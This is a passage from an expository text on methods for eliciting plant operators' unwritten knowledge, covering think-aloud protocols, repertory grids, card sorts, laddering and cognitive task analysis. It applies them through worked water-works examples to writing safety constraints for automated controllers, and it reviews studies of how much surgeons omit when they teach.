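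These operators rarely stated their strategy. They mentioned readings, stages and forecasts, but not why they turned from one to another. Bainbridge had to infer the strategy by listing every switch between types of activity and looking, by trial and error, for the fewest variables that would account for all the switches. Umbers calls the result of such an analysis "purely inferred data". Another analyst might find a different set of variables that fits equally well. The flow diagrams in Bainbridge's paper also follow the protocol of one melting-shop manager. Operators also said little about how they judged quantities. They would say that the power was too high, or name the size of a cut, but rarely give a reason. Beishon and John Cooke had noticed the same silence in people controlling other slow processes.

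### Inside working control rooms

Umbers recorded controllers at work in the room that managed the gas supply of the English West Midlands, a noisier and more complex setting than a simulated steel works. Two of the five controllers declined to take part. The other three each recorded six shifts, spread over mornings, afternoons and nights. Each wore a microphone around his neck, with a switch to start the recorder whenever he had something to say.

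Umbers checked part of what the operators said by comparing the figures they mentioned with the computer's printouts. In more than 95 per cent of cases, they had read the figure correctly to the nearest 1 per cent of the day's final sales. This check confirms their readings but not the reasoning that followed.

An example from an earlier stage of Umbers's study, when he wrote down controllers' explanations by hand, illustrates the difference. At four in the afternoon, one controller observed that gas sales were 14 million cubic feet ahead of the previous day, which had ended at 130 million. He concluded that the day's total could exceed 155 million. Since 130 million plus 14 million is only 144 million, Umbers supposed that the controller had allowed another 11 million for the remaining fourteen hours. The controller never mentioned this allowance, but he did say that he distrusted the computer's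 estimate of 160 million because the night would be warmer. An engineer could record the point about the weather immediately, but would have to guess the rule behind the 11 million.

In *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, Jens Rasmussen (1976) reported less success with recordings from the start-up of thermal power stations. The operators described the plant's state and named the next task, but said little about how they had worked these out. They seldom read out a number unless they had a prescribed value to compare it with, and they said very little about planning. They went into detail only when something unfamiliar came up. Rasmussen thought it more likely that the operators were using mental processes they could not put into words than that they simply found it hard to keep talking for so long. He concluded that recordings like these "can only serve as a guide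 or intermittent indication" of what an operator is doing.

Yet he and a colleague had obtained detailed reasoning from 40 protocols of technicians looking for faults in electronic equipment. The gas controllers, too, talked freely about numbers. The type of work probably explains the difference. A technician with a broken instrument faces a new problem each time, and the gas controllers received new figures every hour and had to turn them into a forecast. Umbers found that prediction and decision-making took up 88 per cent of the gas controllers' goal-directed activity, compared with 32 per cent for electricity grid controllers. By Ericsson and Simon's account, the operators starting up a power station had done the procedure too often to attend to its steps.

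An analyst who wants to hear operators reason should therefore record unusual situations. This is easier in a simulator because, as Hollnagel and colleagues point out, the experimenter knows in advance which disturbance is coming and can prepare to observe it. After the session, the experimenter can play back the recording and ask the operator to comment, but these comments are more likely to contain the plausible explanations that Nisbett and Wilson warned about.

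Operators say most during fault diagnosis, which is also where an accurate account would be most valuable. Brinkman (1993), in *Verbal protocol accuracy in fault diagnosis*, had people diagnose faults and report their thinking either during the task or afterwards, to examine whether either kind of report could be valid without disturbing the work. It is hard to find something to compare the reports with, and Brinkman's *Methodological Problems When Determining Verbal Protocol Accuracy Empirically* (1994) lists choosing suitable observable behaviour, and getting people to produce it, among the problems. A printout can confirm a controller's reading of a gauge, but not the judgement that the reading is acceptable. Bainbridge had to assume that operators' words did not distort their thoughts, and she returned to the value of verbal reports in a 1979 review.

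Operators may also be careful about what they say on tape. French researchers who studied air traffic controllers warned that a controller might describe only the approved way of doing the job. When others pressed for more detail, controllers resented it because they were not sure their explanations were right. Official answers are unhelpful to anyone looking for unwritten habits, since the manual already contains them.

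### From a transcript to a constraint

The furnace study provides most of what an engineer would need to write one good constraint. A newcomer to the steel works might have told a learned controller to keep the present power at or below 50 MW. That rule would never break the limit, but it would make the controller waste power whenever a furnace was in a stage that needed little. The experienced operators' talk points to a better version:

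energy used so far + forecast use for the rest of the half-hour ≤ allowance for the half-hour

The limit was in the contract with the electricity board. The protocols add the variables that belong on the left-hand side of the constraint, including each furnace's next stage and when it will begin. Such variables are probably the most useful thing that think-aloud recordings can offer, because operators name what they look at, and an engineer can then check whether the controller has an instrument for each item. The controller will lack some of these instruments. Rasmussen noticed that operators track the plant partly through incidental signs such as the clicking of relays, which a controller may not receive as measurements.

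Tolerance limits are harder to obtain because operators rarely state them, let alone explain them. But operators do judge readings aloud, and the plant's computer records the readings. If the water operator calls 3.1 metres "all right" on Monday and 2.7 metres "too low" on Thursday, her limit is somewhere between the two, provided nothing else differed. With enough such remarks, an engineer could estimate the limit and see whether it changes with the season or the time of day.

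The order in which operators check things needs interpreting before anyone builds it into a controller. Much of that order exists because a person cannot watch five furnaces at once. A computer can read every sensor at every step, so it gains nothing from copying the sequence. But the order in which operators consider cutting the furnaces' power reflects which batches of steel they are most willing to disturb. This priority between goals could be encoded as penalties of different sizes.

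The largest gap in think-aloud recordings is what operators avoid without thinking, because people can report only what they attend to. The water operator could talk through a hundred ordinary shifts without mentioning her limit for filter 4. To hear about it, an analyst might have to simulate a day when two other filters fail and running filter 4 at full capacity seems the obvious way to meet demand. The operator would then have to decide against it, and might explain why.

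## Sorting, rating and laddering: repertory grids and comparative trials

A think-aloud recording covers only what happens while the recorder is running, which on most shifts is very little. Knowledge engineers can cover more by writing plant conditions, including rare and dangerous ones, on cards and asking the operator to compare, rate or sort them. Operators never do this in their ordinary work. Shadbolt, in *Eliciting Expertise*, calls such tasks "contrived", and calls interviews and thinking aloud "natural" because experts might explain themselves that way without being asked. The best-known contrived task, the repertory grid, comes from psychotherapy.

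### From psychotherapy to expert systems

The American psychologist George Kelly published his theory of personal constructs in 1955. He thought that everyone behaves somewhat like a scientist, forming expectations about what will happen next and revising them when they fail. People build these expectations out of constructs, which are contrasts such as polite versus rude. *Beyond the Repertory Grid* (Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues, 1993) quotes Kelly's definition, in which a construct involves at least three things, two that are alike in some way and one that differs from both. Each construct applies to a limited range of things, so polite versus rude is useful for describing colleagues but not pumps.

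To find a client's constructs, Kelly picked three people from the client's life and asked the client how two of them were alike but different from the third. The answer gave him a contrast with two ends, and the client could then rate everyone else on it. After several rounds, the ratings filled a table, the repertory grid, with a column for each person and a row for each contrast.

Knowledge engineers liked the method because the expert supplies the vocabulary. John Boose of Boeing wrote a program, the Expertise Transfer System, that interviewed experts this way and analysed the results. Boose (1984) reports in *Personal Construct Theory and the Transfer of Human Expertise* that it could produce a first prototype of an expert system in two hours, without a team of knowledge engineers. The first version handled only analysis problems, such as diagnosis. Mildred Shaw and Brian Gaines worked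 on PLANET, a similar set of programs. *Rapid Prototyping Techniques for Expert Systems* (1988) describes how PLANET could also compare one person's grid with another's. In a plant, this might reveal that the day and night shifts judge the same condition differently.

Bradshaw's co-authors include Boose, so they are describing their own tools. In their experience, experts produce more interesting terms when they compare three cases than when they list terms outright, and contrasts drawn from only two cases tend not to apply to others. They mention a physician diagnosing faults in the movement of the heart wall who did not put the key sign, labelled "blue finger" in the grid, into words until he had completed the grid. This is a single case, but anyone writing constraints would worry about an omission like this.

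### A grid for cloudy water

Suppose a knowledge engineer wants to know how the operator at the water works tells apart the conditions that make filter 4's water cloudy. They agree on four conditions: the filter is overloaded, the filter has just come back into service after a wash, storm water is arriving from the river, and the coagulant pump is failing. Coagulant is a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so that the filters can catch it.

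The engineer begins with the overload, the wash and the storm. The operator says that the first two affect one filter and the storm affects them all. For the storm, the pump failure and the overload, she says that the river is brown in a storm and usually clear in the other two. For the wash, the storm and the pump failure, she says that the water turns cloudy within minutes of a wash, while the other two take hours. She then rates all four conditions on each contrast:

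| Contrast (1 = first end, 5 = second end) | Overload | Fresh wash | Storm | Pump failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter – all filters | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| River clear – river brown | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Within minutes – over hours | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Adding up the differences between two conditions' columns, ignoring the signs, is a simple way to measure how alike the conditions are. For the overload and the pump failure, this distance is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. With three contrasts, the greatest possible distance is 12.

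| Pair of conditions | Distance |
|---|---|
| Overload and fresh wash | 1 |
| Storm and pump failure | 4 |
| Overload and pump failure | 5 |
| Fresh wash and pump failure | 6 |
| Overload and storm | 9 |
| Fresh wash and storm | 10 |

The operator's ratings for an overloaded filter and a freshly washed one are almost the same. But the engineer has seen her cut the flow for the overloaded filter and do nothing about the washed one, so he asks why. She explains that a washed filter clears by itself in about half an hour, whereas an overloaded one stays cloudy until someone reduces the flow. They add this as a fourth contrast, "clears by itself – lasts until someone acts", and she rates the four conditions 5, 1, 2 and 5 on it. The distance between the overloaded and washed filters rises from 1 to 5, out of a possible 16.

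Without this distinction, an engineer might write a hard constraint that filter 4's water must never be cloudy, and the controller could then never bring the filter back into service after a wash. The constraint has to treat the first half-hour after a wash differently, perhaps by requiring that the water be sent to waste.

Rows can match too. In the original grid, "one filter – all filters" and "within minutes – over hours" differ by only 4 out of a possible 16, because both conditions that affect every filter develop slowly. The engineer asks whether all the filters have ever turned cloudy quickly. The operator remembers a power cut after which the pumps restarted together and shook dirt loose from every filter at once. She had not thought of this when they chose the four conditions, and it may well need its own constraint.

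Real grids contain matches as close as these. The heart grid that Bradshaw and colleagues print has eight conditions and six contrasts, and its columns for cardiomyopathy and valve disease differ by one step on one contrast. But the distance between two conditions depends on which contrasts happen to be in the grid, and summing the differences weights every contrast equally. A short distance is therefore a reason to ask another question, but poor evidence that the two conditions are alike.

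For *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Nicholson (1992) built a program that volunteers used to record their knowledge of a subject twice, once through a repertory grid and once by describing a small set of examples. The two methods produced equally accurate results, but the grid took more effort. Nicholson thought some of the extra effort came from shortcomings that a better version could fix.

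### Cards and ladders

In a card sort, the expert sorts a set of cards into piles, names the piles, and then sorts the same cards again on a different principle. Shadbolt gives the example of a geologist who sorted 18 igneous rocks seven times, by grain size, colour, origin, olivine, quartz, silica and density. Each rock got seven pile numbers, which an engineer can read as a rule, such as that a rock is andesite if its grain is fine, its colour medium, its origin volcanic, its olivine absent, its quartz possible, its silica below 68 per cent and its density medium.

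This rule is longer than it needs to be, since a fine grain already implies that the rock is volcanic. The seven sorts also never separated dunite, lherzolite and peridotite, so the engineer should next ask what distinguishes them, as with the two cloudy filters.

Card sorts could elicit constraints directly. The cards might describe situations at the water works, and the operator would sort them by whether she would run filter 4 above 80 per cent. One card could describe a day when two other filters fail, and another a large fire. This is much easier than staging either event in a simulator, but she may never have experienced some of the situations and would then have to imagine them.

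Laddering uses a fixed set of questions to build a hierarchy. The knowledge engineer starts from one item and moves down by asking for examples of it, across by asking for alternatives, and up by asking what several items have in common. The engineer also asks how the expert recognises an item and what the key difference is between two items. When Shadbolt's interviewer asked a geologist for the key difference between dolerite and granodiorite, the geologist named the amount of quartz, which then divided most of the other rocks as well.

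The items can be actions or goals as well as objects. If the engineer asks the water operator what running filter 4 gently has in common with washing it early, she may say that both keep the water clear. The engineer can then ask what else she does to keep the water clear, which may bring up habits she had never thought to mention.

Experts often feel that they perform badly at contrived tasks, but Shadbolt reports that their opinion of a technique is no guide to its value. *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques* (Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, 1987) tested an interview, a card sort and a game of twenty questions with an expert on lighting for factory inspection. In twenty questions, the expert asks for the facts she needs to solve a problem, and the engineers infer rules from her requests. The card sort produced fewer rules than the other two techniques. When the expert checked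 all the rules, she accepted a similar proportion from each technique. The rules inferred from her questions were the hardest to use, and a smaller share of them could go into the finished expert system.

### The Nottingham experiments

Shadbolt and his colleagues at the University of Nottingham ran a series of experiments to find out which techniques work best. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, describe the design that several of them shared. Each participant used one natural technique, either a structured interview or protocol analysis of a think-aloud session, followed by one contrived technique, either a card sort or laddering. The researchers rewrote everything the participants said as rules of the form "IF this AND that THEN the other" and counted the conditions. They then calculated

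gain per minute = number of conditions ÷ (minutes of the session + minutes of transcribing and coding)

Suppose a half-hour card sort and a half-hour think-aloud session each yield 60 conditions. If the card sort then takes half an hour to write up, its gain is 60 conditions in 60 minutes, or one a minute. If the think-aloud transcript takes another four and a half hours, its gain is 60 conditions in 300 minutes, or one every five minutes.

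Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, applied this design to archaeologists. Eight were experts on Stone Age flints and eight on pottery, so each combination of techniques was tested on only about two people per specialty. Protocol analysis, in which experts think aloud, was the least efficient technique. It eventually captured a lot of knowledge, some of it hard to get any other way, but it took a long time. Card sorts and laddering did well, and tended to draw out knowledge that the interview and protocol analysis had missed.

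Students are easier to recruit than archaeologists, and their teachers can supply a complete set of correct answers. In *Knowledge Elicitation Techniques in Classificatory Domains*, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1988) used 32 final-year geography students, who identified features left by glaciers. An earlier experiment with the same design had used 32 geology students and igneous rocks. The geology students' combined answers covered the subject well, but a single student's covered only about 30 per cent of it. The geography experiment partly confirmed this result. The geology students were probably making decisions that the sessions did not bring out, rather than lacking knowledge, since those who thought aloud misidentified very few rocks.

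The 30 per cent figure is probably the most important number in the Nottingham work for anyone planning to interview operators. Operators on the same crew are likely to leave out the same things because they all find them obvious, so each operator's 30 per cent isn't a random sample of what there is to know. If it were, five operators would together cover 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. A sixth or seventh interview with the same crew may add very little, and interviewing retired operators or people from another plant might be a better use of the time.

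*Laddering* (Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues, 1994) extended the work beyond rocks and pots. In one experiment, 32 final-year students explained how to diagnose acute abdominal conditions, and laddering was again the most productive of the four techniques. In another, with eight experts on metal corrosion, neither repeating the sessions nor showing the experts the rules made from their earlier answers affected productivity. A third compared two manual versions of laddering with a computer program, and found that the versions differed in yield but people had no preference among them. The researchers also gave personality tests and found that introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but produced more rules.

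The gain-per-minute score favours contrived tasks in two ways. First, as the researchers recognised, a card sort produces answers that are already structured, so they take little time to code. This is a real advantage, because engineers save that time in practice. The second advantage is more doubtful. Because the score counts conditions, the redundant parts of a rule like the one for andesite count in full, while a single remark such as "never above 80 per cent unless there's a fire" adds little, even though it may be more useful to a control engineer than a page of rock rules. The experiments are good evidence that contrived tasks are quick and productive, but much weaker evidence that protocol analysis is a waste of time, especially where it captures things that other methods miss.

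Knowledge is also lost after the expert has spoken. Shadbolt and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which 29 knowledge engineers had three hours to turn two transcripts about lung disease into a knowledge base. Engineers with no theoretical model to guide them captured an average of 41 per cent of the pieces of knowledge on the scoring sheet, compared with 34 per cent for those given a detailed model of diagnosis and 28 per cent for those given a more general model. This embarrassed Shadbolt's group, who were leading advocates of such models. They suggested that people may need time to get used to a model before it helps, but nobody had repeated the experiment.

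### Nothing complete to score against

By 1999 the Nottingham researchers were openly critical of their own experiments. They had too few real experts, and the studies with more people had to rely on students or on trivial subjects, such as identifying fruit, in which everyone is an expert. Nearly all the tasks involved identifying, classifying or diagnosing something. The results on feedback conflicted. Burton's team found in 1990 that showing experts their own rules affected the yield of later sessions, but a 1993 experiment with three times as many experts found no effect.

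The most basic problem was the lack of a gold standard, a complete and correct body of knowledge against which to score real experts. The students' teachers could provide one for an undergraduate subject, but nobody could for the archaeologists, because there was no greater expert to consult.

Engineers cannot replace a gold standard by judging whether the rules look sensible. In the last study in Burton's 1990 paper, people who knew nothing about a subject went through the same elicitation procedure and produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. A plausible set of constraints for a water works therefore does not prove that the person who supplied it has experience running one.

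Shadbolt's examples suggest how errors can go unnoticed. The card-sort table puts rhyolite among the coarse-grained rocks, although geologists describe it as fine-grained. The table lists dacite as fine-grained, but a geologist in the laddering session calls it medium-grained, and the resulting rule repeats this. A reader can catch such errors with a geology textbook, but has no book to check whether an operator's limit for filter 4 is wrong by ten percentage points.

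Nicholson reviews the usual substitutes for a gold standard. Builders of expert systems have compared their programs with a panel of experts, with one independent expert, or with the expert who supplied the rules. They can also pool several experts' accounts and score each person against the pool, as researchers have done with surgeons. These methods are useful, but they measure agreement, and a crew can share an unfounded belief. Comparing a program with the expert who supplied its rules only tests whether the engineer recorded them correctly. Asking experts to assess the program directly is also unreliable, because they tend to be too generous.

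Disagreements among experts can make elicited knowledge hard to use. In the late 1990s, Shadbolt's group gave other research teams material elicited from several specialists in igneous rocks and invited them to build systems from it. The specialists' accounts were inconsistent, and some teams, dismayed by this, abandoned the material and turned to textbooks and other sources. A team working on operators' unwritten knowledge would not have such sources to turn to.

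Other researchers created their own gold standard by inventing a subject for people to learn, much as psychologists had done with the sugar factory. Nicholson describes an experiment by Deffner and Ahrens (1989), who taught 22 people to predict how a simulated person would respond to different meals, collected their rules, and tested the rules on the simulation. This makes the rules easy to score, but people trained so briefly are not experts.

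Engineers can check some constraints against the plant's behaviour. For example, they can look in the records to see whether the water turned cloudy when filter 4 ran above 80 per cent, provided anyone ever ran it that hard for long enough. If nobody did, they would probably learn more about the limit from a supervised trial at 85 per cent on a quiet day than from a second round of interviews. Trials are harder to justify for limits that protect people or expensive equipment, and for those the operator's word may be the best evidence available.

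### Adding time

A repertory grid has no time axis. This matters little for rocks and flints, which stay the same while an expert examines them, but a plant changes, and the right action often depends on what happened earlier and for how long. The water operator could rate her four conditions on "within minutes – over hours", but a rating of 4 doesn't give the number of hours or the order of events. Nobody could recover the rule that a stopped pump stays off for ten minutes from a grid alone.

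Grids and card sorts are therefore better at finding the conditions under which a constraint applies than at finding constraints on sequences. An engineer can learn from them that a fresh wash is different from an overload, but has to ask or measure to find out that the difference lasts half an hour. Putting actions or whole episodes on the cards instead of conditions helps a little, because the operator can then sort episodes by what went wrong, but the engineer still has to work out the timing.

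More recent work on fault diagnosis starts from recorded data, which do have a time axis. *Semi automated knowledge capture and representation* (2021), a paper for a conference on nuclear plant instrumentation, converts sensor readings into symbols and groups similar trends to produce a list of possible rules. A rule might then refer to a level that rises for twenty minutes while the flow stays constant. The method needs no formal elicitation sessions and saved significant time without an equivalent loss of accuracy. Young (2022), in *Capturing symbolic expert knowledge for the development of industrial fault detection*, uses symbols as a common language in which engineers can discuss the trends before anyone turns them into rules. Both deal with recognising faults, which is only part of knowing what a controller must not do in response.

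Duncan and Praetorius drew diagnostic rules from the talk of process operators and devised two tests of how much they had captured, neither of which needs a gold standard. In one, they "starved" operators of information about the plant and checked whether the operators' enquiries were still coherent. In the other, they checked whether novices could understand the strategic statements drawn from the operators.

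The second test is useful for training, but a novice may understand a false rule as easily as a true one. The first is harder to pass by common sense, because an operator with a real strategy should ask for readings in an order that the written rules can predict. If the rules predict a question about the river and she asks when someone last washed the filter, the rules are missing something. If she asks what the reservoir level was an hour ago, or how long the dosing pump has been running, a controller that receives only present readings lacks information she relies on, and the engineer should add it to the state before writing the constraint.

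## Interviews about real work: cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods, many of which start from a real piece of work the expert has done. The interviewer takes the expert back through it and asks what they noticed, how they interpreted it and what else they might have done. People remember incidents in order and usually have a rough idea of how long each part took, so incidents are a good source of the rules about sequence and timing that a repertory grid leaves out.

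Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, dates the term "cognitive task analysis" to the late 1970s. Machines were taking over physical and repetitive work, and the established method of task analysis, recording what people visibly did, missed most of the work that remained. A 2011 review listed more than a hundred methods under the name.

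If an engineer asks the operator at the water works for the procedure for restarting a filter, she will probably give the version in the manual. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, no pilot would take off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that this rule was useful but that a formal operating procedure would hardly allow it. He adds that observers have often seen process control engineers bend the official procedures to get their jobs done.

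Cognitive task analysis also differs from collecting stories, because the interviewer asks about an incident to learn what the person was thinking during it. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, contrast it with the older critical incident technique, which produces an account of what somebody did and what it achieved.

### The critical decision method, pass by pass

The best-known of these methods is the critical decision method. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 while studying fireground commanders for the US Army, according to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. The interviewer goes over a single incident several times, for up to two hours in all. Brown and her co-authors divide the interview into four passes. An invented example, set during one night at the water works, can show what each pass contributes.

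In the first pass, the expert chooses a difficult incident in which their own decisions affected the outcome. The expert then tells the story from start to finish, and the interviewer speaks only to bring them back if they wander off topic. At the end, the interviewer asks whether anything relevant happened before the story began or after it finished.

The operator chooses to describe a night in November when leaves blocked the river intake. She cut the flow from the works, a colleague cleared the screen, she restored the flow, and nobody lost their water. Her account so far doesn't include a rule that an engineer could use.

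In the second pass, the interviewer tells the story back, and the expert corrects it. Together they draw up a timeline and mark the points where it could have gone another way. Emergency commanders in one study found these points by imagining the key scenes in a Hollywood film of the incident. A control room has an advantage over a fireground here, because the plant's own records can correct the times:

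| Time | Event | Flow (litres a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | Intake alarm; she sends a colleague to the screen | 600 |
| 01:20 | She cuts the flow | 400 |
| 03:00 | Her colleague reports that the screen is clear | 400 |
| 03:15 | She starts to raise the flow | 400 |
| 05:15 | The flow is back to normal | 600 |

She made two decisions that matter, to cut the flow and to take two hours over restoring it.

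The third pass concentrates on those decisions. The interviewer has a list of questions, called probes, about which cues were present or absent, what those cues meant, and what the expert expected to happen, considered doing and was unsure of. When asked about the two hours, the operator says she always brings the flow back gently. The reservoir was at three metres and the town was asleep, so she saw no reason to hurry. She didn't consider any other way of doing it.

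An engineer who stopped here might write a constraint from the timeline that is wrong, even though it agrees with both the operator's words and the plant's records. The operator raised the flow by 200 litres a second in eight quarter-hours, so the engineer might limit the controller to a rise of 25 litres a second in any quarter-hour.

The fourth pass consists of "what if" questions. The interviewer asks the operator what she would have done if the reservoir had been nearly empty when the screen came clear. She says she would have brought the flow back in an hour, but no faster. When the interviewer asks why, she explains that fine rust settles in the old main into town when the flow is low, and a sudden rise stirs it up and turns the tap water brown. The interviewer then asks what she would have done if the flow had been low for only ten minutes. She would have put it straight back, because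 nothing would have had time to settle. She would also accept the brown water during a large fire.

Her limit is therefore twice the rate she actually used, and it applies only some of the time. If q is the flow in litres a second, the constraint is roughly

q(t) − q(t − 15 minutes) ≤ 50, after a long spell of low flow

with an exception for fires. "Long" still needs a number. Ten minutes of low flow is harmless by her account, and nearly two hours, as on that night, is not, so further questions can look for the boundary between them. She had never stated this limit because she had never needed to go near it. For the same reason, an engineer could not have found it in the records of that night.

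In the last pass, interviewers often ask three standard questions: how a novice might have behaved, what the expert would change with hindsight, and what advice they would give someone in the same position. Brown and her co-authors report that hospital consultants, interviewed about difficult referrals to intensive care, often responded by describing mistakes they had seen less experienced doctors make. The question about novices may be the most useful of the three for finding constraints, because the answers describe actions to rule out. A novice at the water works would have put the flow straight back to 600, and so would a learned controller whose reward had no term for brown water.

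### How far to trust the answers

When the operator answers a "what if" question by saying that she would take an hour, she is predicting her behaviour rather than remembering it, and Nisbett and Wilson's warning about plausible explanations applies to her account of the rust as well. The interviewer can partly test the answer by asking whether anyone has gone faster. Suppose she recalls that a colleague once restored the flow in ten minutes and forty people rang up about brown water. Then ten minutes is too fast, though the figure of 50 litres a second remains her judgement. If she learned the rule from her predecessor and nobody has broken it, it could be as unfounded as a superstition about opening a valve in two stages.

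The first three passes rely on memory, sometimes of events from years ago. Militello cites a 1987 study in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after their first interview. This is reassuring, but people can also repeat a mistaken story consistently. She also cites interviews with nurses that identified skills missing from the existing training materials. Other nurses judged the findings accurate and useful, but their judgment, like that of the panels that builders of expert systems have used, measures agreement among people with similar training.

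Stronger evidence that the interviews capture something useful comes from teaching. Brown and her co-authors cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which training based on cognitive task analysis had an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores were normally distributed, this would put the average trainee ahead of about four-fifths of the comparison group. But trainees use common sense and can ask when something seems to be missing, so an incomplete set of instructions may be good enough for them but dangerous as a controller's only limits.

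Interviewers are supposed to understand how the expert reached a choice, without judging whether it was right. Brown and her co-authors accept that two experts may choose differently on the same information, both for valid reasons. This attitude probably makes operators more candid, but it also means that a transcript can contain two incompatible limits for the same main, and someone has to decide which one the controller will follow.

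Experts who agree on a cue may not be observing the same thing. Militello trained a team at a children's hospital in Cincinnati to interview physicians about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that is easy to miss early on. The team interviewed four interns, four senior trainees and six senior physicians, and collected 23 incidents. At least two analysts extracted the cues from each incident and resolved their disagreements. One important cue was capillary refill, the time it takes for colour to return to skin after someone presses it. The physicians assessed it in such different ways that the team drew up a separate inventory for it.

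Two operators may both say that they watch for cloudy water, when one holds a sample up to the light and the other reads a meter. A controller will have only the meter, so the interviewer needs to find out whether the meter shows the cloudiness as early as the sample does.

### Shorter interviews and maps of the plant

Critical decision interviews take practice. Militello found that newcomers struggled to draw out a suitable incident, build a timeline before asking detailed questions, and ask the probes at the right moment. The US Navy wanted a method its instructors could use, so she and her colleagues spent two and a half years developing a simpler set of interviews called applied cognitive task analysis.

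Applied cognitive task analysis has three parts, which an interviewer can use together or separately. In the first, the task diagram, the expert divides a job into three to six steps and says which of them take difficult thinking. This usually takes less than twenty minutes and shows the interviewer where to concentrate. The second, the knowledge audit, asks for short examples of particular kinds of expertise, such as noticing that something is wrong, improvising, or predicting what others did not. Hoffman's version includes a question about times when the expert's own judgement disagreed with the equipment. This question is useful in a control room because the answer may describe a faulty instrument whose readings a learned controller would treat as correct.

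In the third part, the simulation interview, the expert works through a made-up incident on paper or in a simulator, then explains each major decision. The interviewer asks which cues led to the decision and what mistakes a less experienced person would make. Because every expert can be given the same incident, their answers are easier to compare than accounts of different real incidents. The interviewer can also choose an event that no one at the plant has experienced.

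To test the methods, Militello trained 23 graduate students who were new to cognitive task analysis in a six-hour workshop. Twelve then interviewed firefighters and eleven interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Subject specialists and psychologists rated the material without knowing which group each student belonged to. They found it relevant, specific to the job and mostly about thinking rather than visible actions. This is encouraging for a utility that can't hire a specialist interviewer, although Militello was evaluating her own methods, and the ratings didn't measure how much the students had missed.

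These interviews follow printed forms, so a language model could ask the questions. It could also read a plant's manuals beforehand to learn the vocabulary that interviewers need for experts to talk freely. The skills that Militello's newcomers lacked would be harder for it, especially knowing when a vague word such as "gently" needs several follow-up questions. Operators may also be reluctant to describe broken rules to their employer's computer system. Fluent transcripts would therefore be weak evidence that such an interview had worked. A better measure is how many known steps or limits the model recovers compared with a human interviewing similar experts.

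Work domain analysis starts from the plant instead of an incident. Jens Rasmussen, who recorded operators starting up power stations, developed much of the thinking behind it. The analyst describes the plant at several levels: its purposes at the top, then quantities that must balance, then functions such as filtering, and finally individual pieces of equipment. Each level explains why the one below it is there and how the plant achieves the one above. For example, Filter 4 is there to remove dirt, and the plant removes dirt to supply safe water.

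Hoffman notes that this analysis relies heavily on documents, which analysts then check and refine with experts. Its advantage is that it covers conditions no operator has experienced. A reservoir's level always falls when water flows out faster than it flows in, so an engineer can derive some constraints without waiting for an incident. But rust in an old main will appear in the analysis only if somebody mentions it. The map is probably most useful as a source of "what if" questions, since an interviewer can ask what would happen if each function on it failed.

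### What surgeons leave out

Several studies have tried to measure how much experts omit when they explain their work, and the best-documented ones are about surgeons. Surgery suits this kind of study because an operation has a beginning, an end and recognisable steps, so researchers can list the steps and count how many a surgeon leaves out.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. The surgeons had instructions to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible, and afterwards they had a chance to add anything they had left out. The lead investigator then went through the films with them, asking about their decisions, and used their answers to draw up a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decision points. (The paper also gives the second number as 14, but its percentages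 fit 16 better.)

The three surgeons, who were known in their department as outstanding teachers, mentioned between 46 and 61 per cent of the steps while teaching. They explained how to carry out between 26 and 50 per cent of them, and described between 25 and 43 per cent of the decisions.

The researchers argue that experts practise a skill until it becomes automatic and have then "literally lost access" to its parts. This is too strong, because the list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one of them could state each item when asked. Some items are ordinary, such as checking that the equipment works and obtaining the patient's consent. A surgeon in the middle of a procedure may leave these out because they are obvious or already done. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and it is the easiest kind to recover.

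A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), used a better list. It is about cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck.

 In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and then interviewed them. The list for comparison came from interviews with three other surgeons, so the people being scored had not written their own test. It had 46 items:

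| Type of step | Items on the list | Left out while teaching, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time. This matters a great deal to a trainee surgeon but less to an engineer writing constraints, who has more reason to worry about the missing decisions. The experts omitted 73 per cent of the decisions, but that figure comes from only three surgeons and a list of five decisions, so it represents about eleven omissions out of fifteen.

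In the interviews, the experts first described the procedure in their own words and covered an average of 20 of the 46 items, or 44 per cent. Structured questions then added 11, bringing the average to 31, or 66 per cent. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the gain. According to the table, the experts had mentioned about 18 items while teaching, so describing the procedure a second time added only about two.

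After all this, the experts had still left out about a third of the list, and the true gap may be larger. The researchers built the list with the same kind of interview they were testing, so anything that surgeons tend to omit even under questioning could be absent from both. If the list contained only 80 per cent of what matters, the full total would be about 58 items, and an expert who mentioned 31 would have covered 54 per cent. The gap could also be smaller than it appears, because the list may include one surgeon's personal habit, and other surgeons would then be marked down for not mentioning it.

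Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared different surgeons instead of questioning the same ones twice. Four trauma surgeons described a procedure from memory, five described it with the instruments to hand, and one took part in a cognitive task analysis. The description from the cognitive task analysis, which an eleventh surgeon approved, was about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the others. The other studies also found an advantage for cognitive task analysis, but the size of the advantage here depends on a single interview, and that surgeon may simply have been better at explaining.

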